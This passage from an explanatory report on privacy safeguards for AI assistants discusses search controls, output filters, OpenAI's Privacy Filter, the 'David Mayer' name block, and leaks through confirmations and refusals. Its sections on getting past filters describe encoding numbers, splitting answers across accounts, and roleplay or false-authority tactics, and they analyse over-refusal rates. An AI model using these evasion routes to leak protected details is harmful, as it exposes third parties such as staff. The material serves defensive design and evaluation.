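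An assistant could rewrite the search instead of refusing it. If a patient asks how to reach Mara in the evening, the assistant could search for the clinic's out-of-hours number without her name. This would serve most people who need a service rather than a particular person. A rewritten search that kept Mara's name could still return the flyer. OpenAI's account of its privacy safeguards doesn't mention rewriting searches.

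A system-prompt rule offers little protection when a program breaks research on a person into small tasks. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks to each of the four stages of their program. They tested four models, and the instruction stopped only 6.88% of GPT-4o's tasks in one stage and no other tasks. Extracting facts from a web page looks like ordinary office work, and that task alone doesn't show that the program is profiling a private person.

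### Excluding sites and redacting pages

A provider can also block its search tool from people-search sites and data brokers. This would probably have prevented some of Grok's answers, since Sherman notes that at least some of the addresses in Futurism's screenshots were attributed to a data broker. It would not have stopped ChatGPT from finding the professor's address in property records.

OpenAI excludes known aggregators of personal data when it collects training data, according to its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025). That policy doesn't cover live search. The deep research blocklist might include these aggregators, but OpenAI doesn't explain what is on it. ChatGPT's agent can't open certain sites associated with harmful or illicit activities. That restriction may not cover people-search sites, because they are generally legal in the United States.

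Redaction lets the assistant use a page without seeing its contact details. Before the model reads the choir flyer, a program replaces the phone number with a placeholder and leaves the concert dates. As with access controls, the model never receives the number. OpenAI's published account doesn't describe redacting search results. Some websites themselves hide email addresses from automated visitors, which may be why Perplexity showed Novak a placeholder instead of his email address.

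Deciding which numbers to remove is difficult. A self-employed electrician's mobile number looks just like Mara's, and his business address may be his home. The software could keep numbers from a business's own contact page. Redaction doesn't prevent reverse lookup, because a search for the number can still bring up the flyer with Mara's name on it, so the software would also need to block searches for personal numbers. Even a redacted page can reveal someone's workplace or weekly routine.

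### Limiting repeated searches about one person

A limit on the number of searches about one person would make detailed profiles harder to build. GPT-4o returned about eight facts per scientist with ordinary web search and about 70 when it ran inside the repeated-search program. A limit would do much less to protect a home address, because a single search can be enough to find it.

To enforce such a limit, the software has to recognise that searches for "Mara Lind", "the nurse who ran the choir" and a username all concern the same woman. It also has to keep a record across conversations of whom each user has looked for. That record would itself be sensitive, because it could expose a journalist's investigation or show that an employee had been looking up a harassment lawyer.

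OpenAI documents monitoring for abuse but not a limit on searches per person. A limit inside ChatGPT also wouldn't restrict someone who builds their own program, as Chen and colleagues did. The company that supplies the program's search results would have to count the searches, and a user could split them among several suppliers.

### Removing or delisting the page

If the choir deletes the flyer, no assistant can read it there. Deletion is the only control in this section that works whichever assistant someone uses, but copies may remain in web archives and on other sites. Chen and colleagues worked with volunteers who had all felt that the information was out of their control. They helped the volunteers send erasure requests to publishers and platforms, and got some original pages and their copies removed.

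Delisting removes a page from search results but leaves it online. Google accepts requests to remove results that show a person's phone number, home address or email address. In the European Union, people can also ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in searches for their name. But the flyer might still appear in a search for the choir, and an assistant that learned about the choir elsewhere could run that search even if the user wouldn't think to. An assistant that uses a different search engine might still find the page by searching for Mara's name.

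Publishers can reduce the problem before anyone complains. Chen and colleagues suggest using initials in award announcements that don't need full names, linking a person's profiles only with permission, and removing hidden data from files. Of the 49 PDFs their program collected, 15 had hidden data that revealed the author or similar details. Chen and colleagues also tried adding false facts to personal pages, or instructions for models to ignore their task, but this worked in at most 0.23% of cases.

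### Legitimate searches and stalking

The same controls affect people with good reasons to search. In the table, "undocumented" means OpenAI doesn't mention the control in its published account of its privacy safeguards.

| Control | Status | Finding a tradesperson or official | Journalism or checking a landlord | Stalking and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the search | Documented by OpenAI | Works if the model recognises the public role | May block the research | Stops many plain requests |
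| Rewriting the search | Undocumented | Usually finds the office or business | May omit the person being investigated | Private details may still appear |
| Excluding people-search sites | Documented for training data, unclear for search | Little effect | Removes one source | Removes an easy source but leaves public records |
| Redacting contact details | Undocumented | May hide a sole trader's number | Leaves most facts but makes contact harder | Hides the number but may leave the workplace |
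| Limiting repeated searches | Undocumented | Little effect | Can stop a long investigation | Slows profiling but not a single lookup |
| Removing or delisting the page | Available from publishers and search engines | Little effect unless the person requests it | Can hide evidence | Helps until someone finds a copy |

Searches for the contact details of tradespeople and officials are easier to allow, because they publish those details so that people can reach them. Searches by journalists are harder to allow, because a journalist may need to investigate someone who doesn't want attention, and a stalker can claim to be a journalist. A provider could offer verified news organisations a separate product with fewer limits, but freelancers might struggle to qualify.

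A ban on searching property records would be too broad, because it would also stop tenants from checking who owns a rental. A provider could instead let users look up the owner of an address, as tenants usually want to do, but block searches for a named person's address, which is what a stalker usually wants. That rule would have kept the professor's address private without stopping the tenant. But someone who had followed a woman home could still use the permitted search to learn her name if she owned the house.

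## Filters on questions and replies

Mara's home number may still get into the context window despite the controls on records and searches, because a field is mislabeled or a search brings up the choir flyer. If the model then includes the number in its reply, only an output filter can keep the patient from seeing it. Operators can also filter questions, which stops some requests before the software retrieves anything.

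A filter can block the whole message, redact the sensitive part, or have a model rewrite the reply without it. Blocking is simplest, but the user also loses anything useful in the reply. Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the operator must hold the text back until the filter has checked it or risk cutting it off partway through.

The table shows the main kinds of filter, roughly from simple to complex. Lists of names and values come last because they raise problems of their own.

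| Filter | What it checks | When it acts | Usual action | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The characters in a question or reply | The text has the form of a phone or card number | Redact | Flags order numbers, misses digits written as words |
| Named-entity recognition | Each word and its neighbours | A word looks like the name of a person or place | Redact | Flags public figures, misses unusual names |
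| Trained classifier | A longer stretch of text | A score for a category such as "private phone number" is high enough | Redact | Misses details that appear without context |
| Second model | The question and reply together, often with the operator's rules | The model judges that the reply discloses something | Block or rewrite | Judges similar replies differently, adds delay and cost |
| List | Names or other exact values | The text matches an entry | Block | Stops namesakes, misses variants |

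### Patterns and named entities

Pattern filters work well on card numbers because the last digit is a check digit calculated from the others. A random string of digits passes the check only one time in ten, so the filter can ignore most order numbers. Phone numbers have no check digit, and a pattern filter can't distinguish Mara's home number from the clinic's switchboard number.

Names have no fixed form, so filters detect them with named-entity recognition, which uses a model trained to label words as people, places or organisations. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines this with patterns and other rules. In *SPY*, Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) argue that such tools flag too much because they treat every name as personal information, even that of a company's chief executive. To measure this, they had a language model write 4,491 medical consultations and 4,197 legal questions,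 which mixed invented contact details for each text's supposed author with other names and numbers.

The table gives results for the medical texts. Recall is the share of personal details that the tool found, and precision is the share of flagged items that were in fact personal details.

| Tool | Names: precision | Names: recall | Phone numbers: precision | Phone numbers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
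| Presidio | 17.1% | 80.4% | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, with an instruction | 73.0% | 62.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained on the legal texts | 86.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 96.9% |

Presidio has very low precision on SPY, which counts only the writer's own details as personal information. If a patient's message included a neighbour's phone number, flagging it would count as a false alarm. A clinic that wants to protect third parties would want that number flagged, so these precision figures are a poor guide to how Presidio would do there. Its recall is more worrying, since it missed about a third of the writers' own phone numbers. DeBERTa, a small model that Savkin and colleagues trained for the task, did much better, although the same language model had written both its training and test texts.

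### Trained classifiers

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free classifier small enough to run on a laptop. It uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate whether the token belongs to one of eight categories, such as private names, phone numbers, addresses and dates. It then picks the most likely consistent sequence of labels, which makes it less likely to mask only half of a phone number. OpenAI designed it to mask personal information in documents, logs and training data, but an operator could run it on replies too.

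On PII-Masking-300k, a set of machine-generated texts in six languages, Privacy Filter had 98% recall and 94% precision. Its precision rose to 97% after OpenAI corrected the labels. On SPY, it had 79.5% recall and 41.4% precision, partly because of SPY's narrow definition. Both figures rose to about 96% when OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of SPY's training texts. An operator shouldn't expect the PII-Masking-300k results on its own conversations without similar training.

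In another of OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 92% of phone numbers when the sentence identified the number before giving it, 57% when the explanation came after the number, and 32% when the text was just the number. For home addresses, the figures were 41%, 37% and 21%. A chatbot's natural answer to "What is Mara Lind's home number?" is the number by itself, so the operator should give the filter the question as well as the reply.

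The filter's eight categories don't include health, so in "Mara Lind is having chemotherapy", it could mask her name but not the treatment. It might also mask her name when a patient asks which nurse runs the diabetes sessions. The filter can mask harmless details too. In the sample email OpenAI published with the release, it removes the date of a product launch and the reference number of a project file.

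The classifier also performs worse outside English. In a test where the explanation came first, it caught 95.6% of personal details in English but 71.5% to 82.1% in eleven other languages. OpenAI recommends extra caution in medical settings, along with testing on local data and some human review.

### A second model as judge

A language model can evaluate a reply together with the question, so it can detect that a bare number answers a request for someone's home phone number. It can also apply the clinic's rule about recipients if the software identifies the person asking. For example, it could remove the reason for Mara's absence from a reply to her colleagues.

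Some companies train models specifically to filter questions and replies. Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, labels an exchange safe or unsafe using a list of categories that includes privacy. In Meta's own English-language test, it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies across all the categories.

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models recognise disclosures after an attack. The researchers sent 25,000 adversarial requests for personal details to each of five models and had many different judges label the 125,000 replies. The judges often disagreed. Some missed disclosures that were in code. Others understood the text but disagreed about what counts as a disclosure, for example when a reply put the details in a fictional story or explained where to look for them.

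People then labelled 350 of the replies, 218 of them as disclosures.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 safety models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best single safety model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote of 5 general models | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best single general model | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| Agent with 33 tools | 85.4% | 0.71 |

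The vote of the 12 safety models agreed with people less often than a judge that called every reply a disclosure, which would have agreed 62% of the time. Adding more judges doesn't help much if most of them make the same mistakes. The agent did best because it could investigate, for instance by running a decoder on text that might be encoded. Nakka and colleagues built it to audit replies afterwards, and it might be too slow for a patient waiting for the clinic's opening hours.

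These were replies to deliberate attacks. Ordinary conversations should be easier to judge, but operators add a second model largely because they expect attacks.

### Why most alarms can be false

When leaks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if the filter scores well. Suppose an assistant writes a million replies and 1,000 of them leak personal information. A filter with 95% recall catches 950 of those and misses 50. If it also stops 1% of the 999,000 harmless replies, it raises 9,990 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms (950 of 10,940) are then correct.

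In general, if $\pi$ is the share of replies that leak, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies that the filter stops), then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be right. Meta measured a rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3, which would produce almost 40,000 false alarms here, although everyday questions about opening hours are probably easier to classify than the examples in Meta's test.

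By the same formula, an operator can't assume that a filter will be as precise in use as it was on a benchmark. OpenAI measured its 97% precision on texts full of personal details, and most replies from a clinic's assistant contain none. Precision rises when more replies leak, as in an attack. If half of the replies in a session leak, 99% of the same filter's alarms are right, so it would make sense for the clinic to treat further alarms in a suspicious session more strictly.

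Having people check every alarm would mean reading 10,940 replies, and the reviewers would see the details the clinic wants to protect. Sending only the flagged replies to a second model would take less work. If that model keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, 855 true and 999 false alarms remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms are correct, but another 95 leaks are missed.

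The action the filter takes matters as much as the score. Most patients would hardly notice if it wrongly masked a reference number in a long reply, but they would notice if it deleted the whole reply.

### Blocked names and the "David Mayer" episode

A filter that blocks a list of names doesn't have to judge what is sensitive, but it has drawbacks. Around the start of December 2024, users found that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It replied that it was unable to produce a response and ended the chat. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that people had to open a new window to continue.

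404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also ended the chat with an error wherever they appeared in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. Turley had written that ChatGPT defamed him, but he told 404 Media that he hadn't sued OpenAI and didn't know why the error occurred. Spelling "David Mayer" backwards and asking ChatGPT to read it from right to left ended the chat too. The question didn't contain the name in its normal form, so the block must have applied to the model's reply.

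OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, according to ZME Science. Within days, ChatGPT could write the name again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* listed several others that still caused the error. OpenAI didn't explain why those names were affected. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that in at least one case OpenAI had answered a deletion request by blocking the person's name, and argues that this approach can't work for large numbers of people.

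A block like this affects everyone with the same name. When Entrepreneur asked about David Mayer after the fix, ChatGPT replied that the name was relatively common and could refer to several people. Before the fix, none of them could have used ChatGPT to edit a CV with their name at the top. The block could also fail to cover the person it was meant for. Many users assumed this person was David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but ChatGPT would discuss him freely as "David de Rothschild". He said he had never asked OpenAI to remove his name.

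Entrepreneur also mentions a warning from Ars Technica that such blocks give attackers a new way to interfere with a chatbot. Anyone who knows a blocked name can put it in a web page, email or uploaded file, and an assistant will stop if it repeats the name while summarising the text. If the clinic's assistant blocked "Mara Lind", a patient could disable it for a whole group chat by mentioning her.

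A name block would stop the clinic's assistant from answering "Whose number is this?" or "Who is off for chemotherapy?", where the reply would disclose only her name. But it would also stop the assistant from giving out her work extension or confirming that a patient's appointment is with her. A narrower filter would act only when her name and a protected detail appear in the same exchange.

### Hashed deletion lists

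A list of people who have asked for deletion is itself sensitive, so a developer can make it harder to read by storing hashes instead of names or numbers. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but no one can calculate the text directly from the string. The filter puts each name or number in a reply into a standard form, hashes it, and checks whether the result is on the list.

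The developers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, planned a filter of this kind. *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the policy for version 1.0, in which the developers promise a regularly updated file of hash values based on the deletion requests they receive. Anyone running the model could download the file and use it as an output filter.

Neither version's download page offered such a filter. swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the page for version 1.0, advises users to download and apply the filter every six months, but also says it doesn't exist yet. According to swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the page for the smaller model in the newer version, the developers now try to handle deletion requests by updating their training data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. That may not be enough for facts the model has already memorised, because Xu and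 colleagues made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, and removing text from later training data doesn't remove what the earlier weights contain.

A hashed list would have been vulnerable to guessing. If Mara's number has six digits, there are only a million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second and see which ones are on the list. Names are also easy to guess from a directory. A company that runs its own filter can prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash, but this doesn't work for a public file, because everyone who runs the filter needs the key.

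Hashing also means the filter catches only exact matches. If the standard form doesn't account for a middle initial or a missing area code, the hash is different and the filter lets the text through. People run Apertus on their own computers, so they could also leave the filter out.

### What gets past a filter

Users can ask for the same fact in another form. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter caught about 67% of details when digits were written as words and 63% when there were extra spaces. It caught 98% of email addresses and web links with "at" or "dot" written out. A simple pattern for digits would miss any number written in words unless the software first converted it to digits. OpenAI also tested conversations in which someone says early on that a code word will stand for an account number, and gives the number much later. The classifier missed the number more often when the two were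 further apart.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a passage copied from the training data, the model has to choose another. The filter stopped every exact copy, but the models still produced copies with small changes. Users could also get around exact matching by asking for a different style, such as capital letters. The researchers evaded the filter against copied code in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, with similarly small changes.

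A filter of this kind could cause harm when applied to a phone number. If it forbids the last digit of Mara's number, the model may write the digit as a word, which still discloses the number, or choose a different digit and give the patient somebody else's number.

A filter that judges meaning would catch many of these cases. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no such filter can catch them all. Suppose the model adds a secret digit $k_i$ to each digit $d_i$ of Mara's number and keeps only the last digit of the sum:

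$$c_i=(d_i+k_i)\bmod 10.$$

If the secret digits are random and the filter doesn't have them, every possible reply is equally likely whatever her number is, so even a very capable filter cannot tell the encoded number from any other string of digits. A filter that also reads the question would find the secret digits if the user typed them there. But with public-key encryption, the user can supply a key that encrypts the message without revealing the key that decrypts it.

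A reply could also be a computer program that prints the number when run. Computer scientists have long known that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can also assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, as with the paired questions in PrivQA. For example, someone might get the first three digits of Mara's number in one reply and the last three in another. A filter that checks each reply separately would find only two short numbers, and one that checks the whole conversation would still miss the other half if the user asked for it from a second account.

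These arguments rule out a perfect filter for an assistant that can write anything. They matter less for the clinic, whose patients don't need encrypted text or computer programs, so it can block both, along with anything else the filter can't read. For sensitive settings, Glukhov and colleagues suggest going further and allowing only replies from an approved set. For questions about staff, the clinic could use a fixed sentence with blanks for a name and a work extension.

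Personal information in ordinary language is harder to filter. "Mara finishes at the oncology ward in June" contains no diagnosis or number, so a classifier with fixed categories wouldn't flag the illness, though a second model would probably detect it. When a patient types in a number and asks if it is Mara's, the reply may be just "yes". A second model that receives the question can block this reply without having her number, as long as its rule covers any answer about whether a number is right. It needs access to her record only if it has to check whether the answer is true.

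### Filters don't need the model's cooperation

The filter checks everything the model writes, even if a user has got around the model's rules by asking it to play a character without restrictions, claiming to be Mara's manager, or describing an emergency. If the filter works by matching patterns, these tactics don't change what it matches. A second model is less dependable as a filter, because it reads text that the user has influenced and the same tactics may work on it.

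A filter is also easier to test than a system-prompt rule. The clinic can save several thousand replies, have someone mark the leaks, and run each new version of the filter on the same set. Changing a system-prompt rule changes the replies, so the clinic has to generate and mark new ones. The clinic can also correct a faulty pattern in the filter the same afternoon it finds the mistake, and keep the filter when it moves to a new model.

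Unlike a company that filters conversations about everyone, the clinic also has a list of the numbers it wants to protect. Suppose it employs 40 people with six-digit home numbers. Its filter could convert number words to digits, remove spaces, and look for only those 40 numbers. A random six-digit number would match one of them 0.004% of the time. Even if all 999,000 harmless replies contained such a number, there would be about 40 false alarms instead of 9,990. The filter would let the switchboard number through without having to classify it. If the software also gives the filter the account type from the login, the filter can let Mara's manager have her number and still remove it from replies to patients.

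## When a reply or a refusal gives the fact away

A filter that looks for the clinic's 40 staff home numbers can help someone confirm one of them. Suppose a patient who thinks he has found Mara's number asks the assistant to repeat it. If the filter masks the number, he learns that it belongs to someone on the staff, and if it doesn't, he learns that his guess was wrong. The clinic could mask every number that looks private, but this would cause more false alarms. It could also let through any number the patient typed himself, but then it would need another safeguard to stop the assistant from answering "yes" if he asks whether the number is Mara's.

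An assistant can reveal a protected fact without stating it by confirming or denying a guess, by refusing only when there is something to hide, or by letting the fact influence what it writes about something else. In each case, the reader infers the fact by considering how the assistant would have replied if the fact were different.

### Confirming a guess

If a patient asks whether Mara has cancer, a "yes" discloses her diagnosis. Finding her phone number takes more questions, because a single guess is almost always wrong. But the patient can ask about part of the number, such as whether the first digit is above 4. Each honest answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty questions are enough to find a six-digit number ($2^{20}$ is just over a million).

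A "no" can disclose as much as a "yes". If the assistant tells a colleague that Jo doesn't have cancer but won't discuss Mara, he will draw his own conclusion. A rule against confirming guesses therefore has to cover wrong guesses too:

> If someone asks you to confirm a personal detail about a staff member, reply that you can't discuss staff members' personal details. Give this reply whether the detail is right or wrong, and whether or not you have the information.

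Two 2025 audits tested defences against questions that ask for confirmation. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) put 20 records in a model's prompt and, in about half of the runs, replaced one with a record containing a unique string of characters. They then asked a question whose answer depended on whether the string was there. Someone who learned nothing from the replies would guess right half the time.

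The tests covered two system-prompt rules against disclosing the records and a separate defence in which GPT-5 checked each reply for leaks. The GPT-5 check stopped a direct command to print every record, but none of the three defences stopped the question about the string, which worked every time on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1.

GPT-5 had little chance of catching these leaks, because its instructions included the records and the reply but not the user's question. A reply of "1" contains nothing from the records. The two rules were also poorly suited to stopping the attack, because neither mentioned confirming a guess, although the stricter one banned revealing any additional information about the records.

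*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives two rules to stop a model from disclosing whether a particular text is in its context window. The first tells the model not to reveal, confirm or deny that the text is there. The second, stricter rule tells it to answer "No" to every such request. The paper doesn't report separate results for these rules; its results are for a third defence, in which a second model reads the question and the reply and looks for leaks.

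The table shows how well an auditor could tell whether a record was present, for each of four methods of answering questions from private examples. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Direct question, no defence | Direct question, with defence | Reworded question, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on a label | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Combining label probabilities | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
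| Combining keywords | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Averaging the meaning of replies | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

The defence fully blocked the direct question with only one of the four methods. It failed with all four when the auditor asked whether the context contained something close in meaning to the record.

Xia and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, and the defence might work better with a current one. But when Choi and colleagues tested the same model, their questions revealed almost nothing, probably because it was bad at following them. An operator that sees a low leakage rate should therefore check that its test questions can draw information out of an unprotected assistant.

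Neither audit used a secret belonging to the user, so the results apply fairly directly to third parties. An auditor checking whether a string they already have is in the records is much like a patient checking whether a number they already have is Mara's.

A model that always answers "No" gives a false answer whenever the guess is right. If it slips and says "Yes" even once, the patient can be almost certain that the guess is right, because a wrong guess should never produce that answer.

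### When a refusal is informative

Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that Mara is seriously ill. He asks the assistant why she has swapped her shifts. If she is ill, the diagnosis in her record makes the model cautious and it refuses 90% of the time. If she isn't, it refuses 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one refusal raises his estimate to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.3\times0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.36}=25\%.$$

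The effect of several refusals is easier to see in odds. If $r_1$ is the chance of a refusal when she is ill and $r_0$ the chance when she isn't, each refusal multiplies the odds that she is ill by $r_1/r_0$, which is 3 here. The odds start at 1 to 9, and three independent refusals multiply them by 27, to 3 to 1. The colleague's estimate is now 75%, even though the assistant hasn't told him anything about her health.

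The colleague would probably learn less by asking the same question three times, because the model may refuse each time for the same reason. Questions about her shifts, her return date and whether the team should send flowers are closer to independent. He also needs a rough estimate of the two refusal rates, which he can get by asking about people whose health he already knows.

An answer is informative too. If the assistant explains the swap, the colleague's estimate of the chance that she is ill falls from 10% to about 1.6%, because the assistant would have answered only 10% of the time if she were ill.

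Other safeguards can also give information away. The message "You don't have permission to open Mara Lind's oncology file" shows that she has one, so the software should give the same message when no such file exists. When ChatGPT ended chats that contained certain names, anyone could work out that OpenAI was treating those names differently.

### Refusing without using the secret

A refusal leaves the odds that Mara is ill unchanged only if $r_1/r_0=1$, that is, if the assistant is equally likely to refuse whether or not she is ill.

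The same condition applies to the assistant's other replies. Suppose it refused 30% of the time whether or not Mara was ill, and answered honestly otherwise. The refusals would reveal nothing, but the answers would disclose her illness 70% of the time. If the honest answer to a question is the secret, the assistant has to refuse every time. It can still answer a question about Saturday's rota by saying that Mara isn't working, provided it uses the same words for a nurse who is on holiday.

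Researchers working on statistical databases had already faced this problem. These databases answer questions about groups, and a program called an auditor tries to protect individuals by deciding which questions to answer. Shmatikov explains in *Query Auditing* that the auditor has to check whether a new answer would reveal something when combined with earlier ones. Checking past answers for leaks is a different task, because the database has already given them out.

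Suppose someone asks for the longest sick leave among three nurses, Mara, Jo and Ana, and the database answers 59 days. He then asks about Jo and Ana alone. If one of them took 59 days, the database can safely answer 59, because Mara's leave could be any length up to that. If neither did, a lower answer would show that Mara took 59 days, so the auditor refuses. Because it refuses only in that case, the refusal also shows that Mara took 59 days.

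*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), the journal version of a 2005 paper, calls its solution simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. The user could work out (simulate) that decision, so a refusal tells him nothing new. In the example, the auditor checks whether any figures consistent with the first answer could make the second answer revealing. Some could, so it refuses whatever the true figures are.

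A simulatable auditor refuses some questions that the database could safely answer. If Jo had taken 59 days, for example, an answer would not have exposed Mara, but the auditor would still refuse. How many useful answers are lost depends on the type of question. Whether two totals reveal one person's figure usually depends only on who is in each group. So after giving the whole team's total, the database can refuse to give the total for everyone except Mara without revealing anything about how much leave she took.

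*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another approach, in which the auditor works out what each refusal has revealed and accounts for it when deciding whether to answer the next question. Either way, the software has to remember what it has already answered. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) points out that tracking earlier questions takes a lot of computation, and that people can get around the limits by sharing their answers.

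The clinic can apply the principle by having its software decide whether to answer before the model reads Mara's record, using only the question's subject and the user's account type. Ordinary access controls work this way when they block a field without checking its contents. If the diagnosis isn't in the context window, it can't make the model's replies about Mara more cautious than its replies about Jo.

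Over-refusal can be severe if the clinic instead tells the assistant to refuse every question about why someone's shifts have changed. In the example, the assistant refused 36% of such questions, assuming that 10% of the nurses people ask about are ill. Refusing all of them would withhold another 64 answers in every 100 questions, 63 of them about nurses who weren't ill. The clinic could keep the assistant somewhat useful by having it always give the new shifts and never the reason.

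### Limiting what an answer can reveal

Differential privacy relaxes this condition by letting the two probabilities differ by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ in either direction, plus a small allowance $\delta$. In Mara's example, the probabilities of a refusal differ by a factor of 3, and those of an answer differ by a factor of 7 in the other direction (70% against 10%), so $\varepsilon$ would be $\ln 7$, or about 1.95, for one question.

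Several methods try to give this guarantee for records in a model's prompt. In the voting method, the software splits the records into groups and asks the model the same question once with each group. It then adds random noise to the vote counts and returns the winning label. Replacing one record can change only one vote, and the noise hides the change. Other methods combine probabilities, keywords or numerical representations of whole replies instead of votes.

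Choi et al. and Xia et al. both tested the guarantee for a single question when one record is replaced. They repeatedly guessed whether a planted record was present and used the results to calculate the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could explain their success. For example, if the auditor detects the record in 74% of the runs where it is present and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others, the ratio is 7.4, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 7.4$, or about 2.

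Choi and colleagues found that leakage rose with $\varepsilon$, as the theory predicts. On one dataset, the voting method with Llama had a measured $\varepsilon$ of 0.74 when the guaranteed limit was 1, and 2.03 when the limit was 8. They measured leakage from the noisy vote counts, which reveal more than the final label a user would see. The methods also made answers less accurate. Some of this loss remained without noise because each group contains fewer examples than the full prompt.

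Xia and colleagues got closer to the theoretical limit and found two mistakes in how earlier work set the amount of noise. The table gives the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with their results, so a value above the promised $\varepsilon$ means the guarantee has failed.

| Promised $\varepsilon$ | Voting, corrected noise | Voting, older noise formula | Averaged replies, one group, incorrect noise |
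|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 3.10 |
| 8 | 7.88 | 7.90 | 12.96 |
| 16 | 15.06 | 17.30 | 25.22 |

The older formula fails only at an $\varepsilon$ of 16, where the guarantee protects very little because it allows the ratio to reach almost 9 million. The error in the method that averages replies is more serious because it breaks the guarantee even at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. The designers had underestimated how far one record could move the average when all the records are in one group. Xia and colleagues also planted a common programming mistake, using the variance of the noise as its standard deviation, and measured an $\varepsilon$ of 9.62 when the guaranteed limit was 8.

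These methods could help a clinic that wants to sort patients' messages using past messages as examples. They can't help the assistant give out Mara's work extension, because that answer depends on a single record, which differential privacy would hide. The guarantee also weakens with each question. Ten questions at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 each can add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

### Messages that hint at an illness

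A reply can also disclose a fact that nobody asked about. *InferPriv*, published by Huang and colleagues in October 2026, measures this in routine messages. An assistant with notes about its user replies to a hotel, travel organiser or colleague. The notes point to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or debt. The test includes only tasks that the assistant can complete without accommodating that attribute. Another model then reads the reply and guesses what is private about the user.

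The table shows how often at least one of five replies gave the attribute away. "Stated" means the reply contained a word from a list of names for the attribute. "Inferred" is how often the other model's top guess was right, minus how often it named the attribute when the notes contained no trace of it.

| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
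|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy prompt told the assistant not to overshare and to include only details the recipient needed. It nearly eliminated direct statements of private information in three of the five models, but the information could still be inferred in 13.0% to 33.4% of cases across all five. It barely affected usefulness, since the share of replies that met all the task's requirements fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

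Most of the hints came from assistants giving help that the task didn't require. An assistant booking a room for someone with diabetes might request a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication.

Part of the gap between "stated" and "inferred" comes from the word lists. The list for diabetes doesn't include insulin, and the one for Judaism doesn't include keeping kosher, so a reply that mentioned either counted as a hint. A reasonably good output filter would catch such obvious clues, but it would have more trouble with a request for a quiet room away from the lift, which hinted at insomnia but could come from any guest.

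Giving GPT-6.1-Sol more time to reason reduced direct statements under the ordinary prompt from 18.1% to 4.9%, but inferred leaks fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the privacy prompt, extra reasoning made no consistent difference. Deleting the name of the condition from the notes barely changed GPT-6.1-Sol's inferred leaks (21.0% with the name, 20.6% without it) because the notes still listed things like insulin and glucose monitors. Keeping the whole note out of the context window should work better, since the tasks didn't need it.

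The secrets belonged to the assistant's own user, and the assistant had instructions to accommodate that user's needs, which encouraged it to volunteer the details that gave the secrets away. The clinic's assistant has less reason to do that for Mara when a patient asks about an appointment, so these percentages may be too high for third parties. But a manager might ask it to write a considerate rota, and it could add that Mara should avoid infectious patients and have Tuesdays free, which would let her colleagues guess a lot. Mara also couldn't remove these hints first, as a user could when reading a draft about himself, because she won't see the rota until everyone else does.

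### Traces in unrelated text

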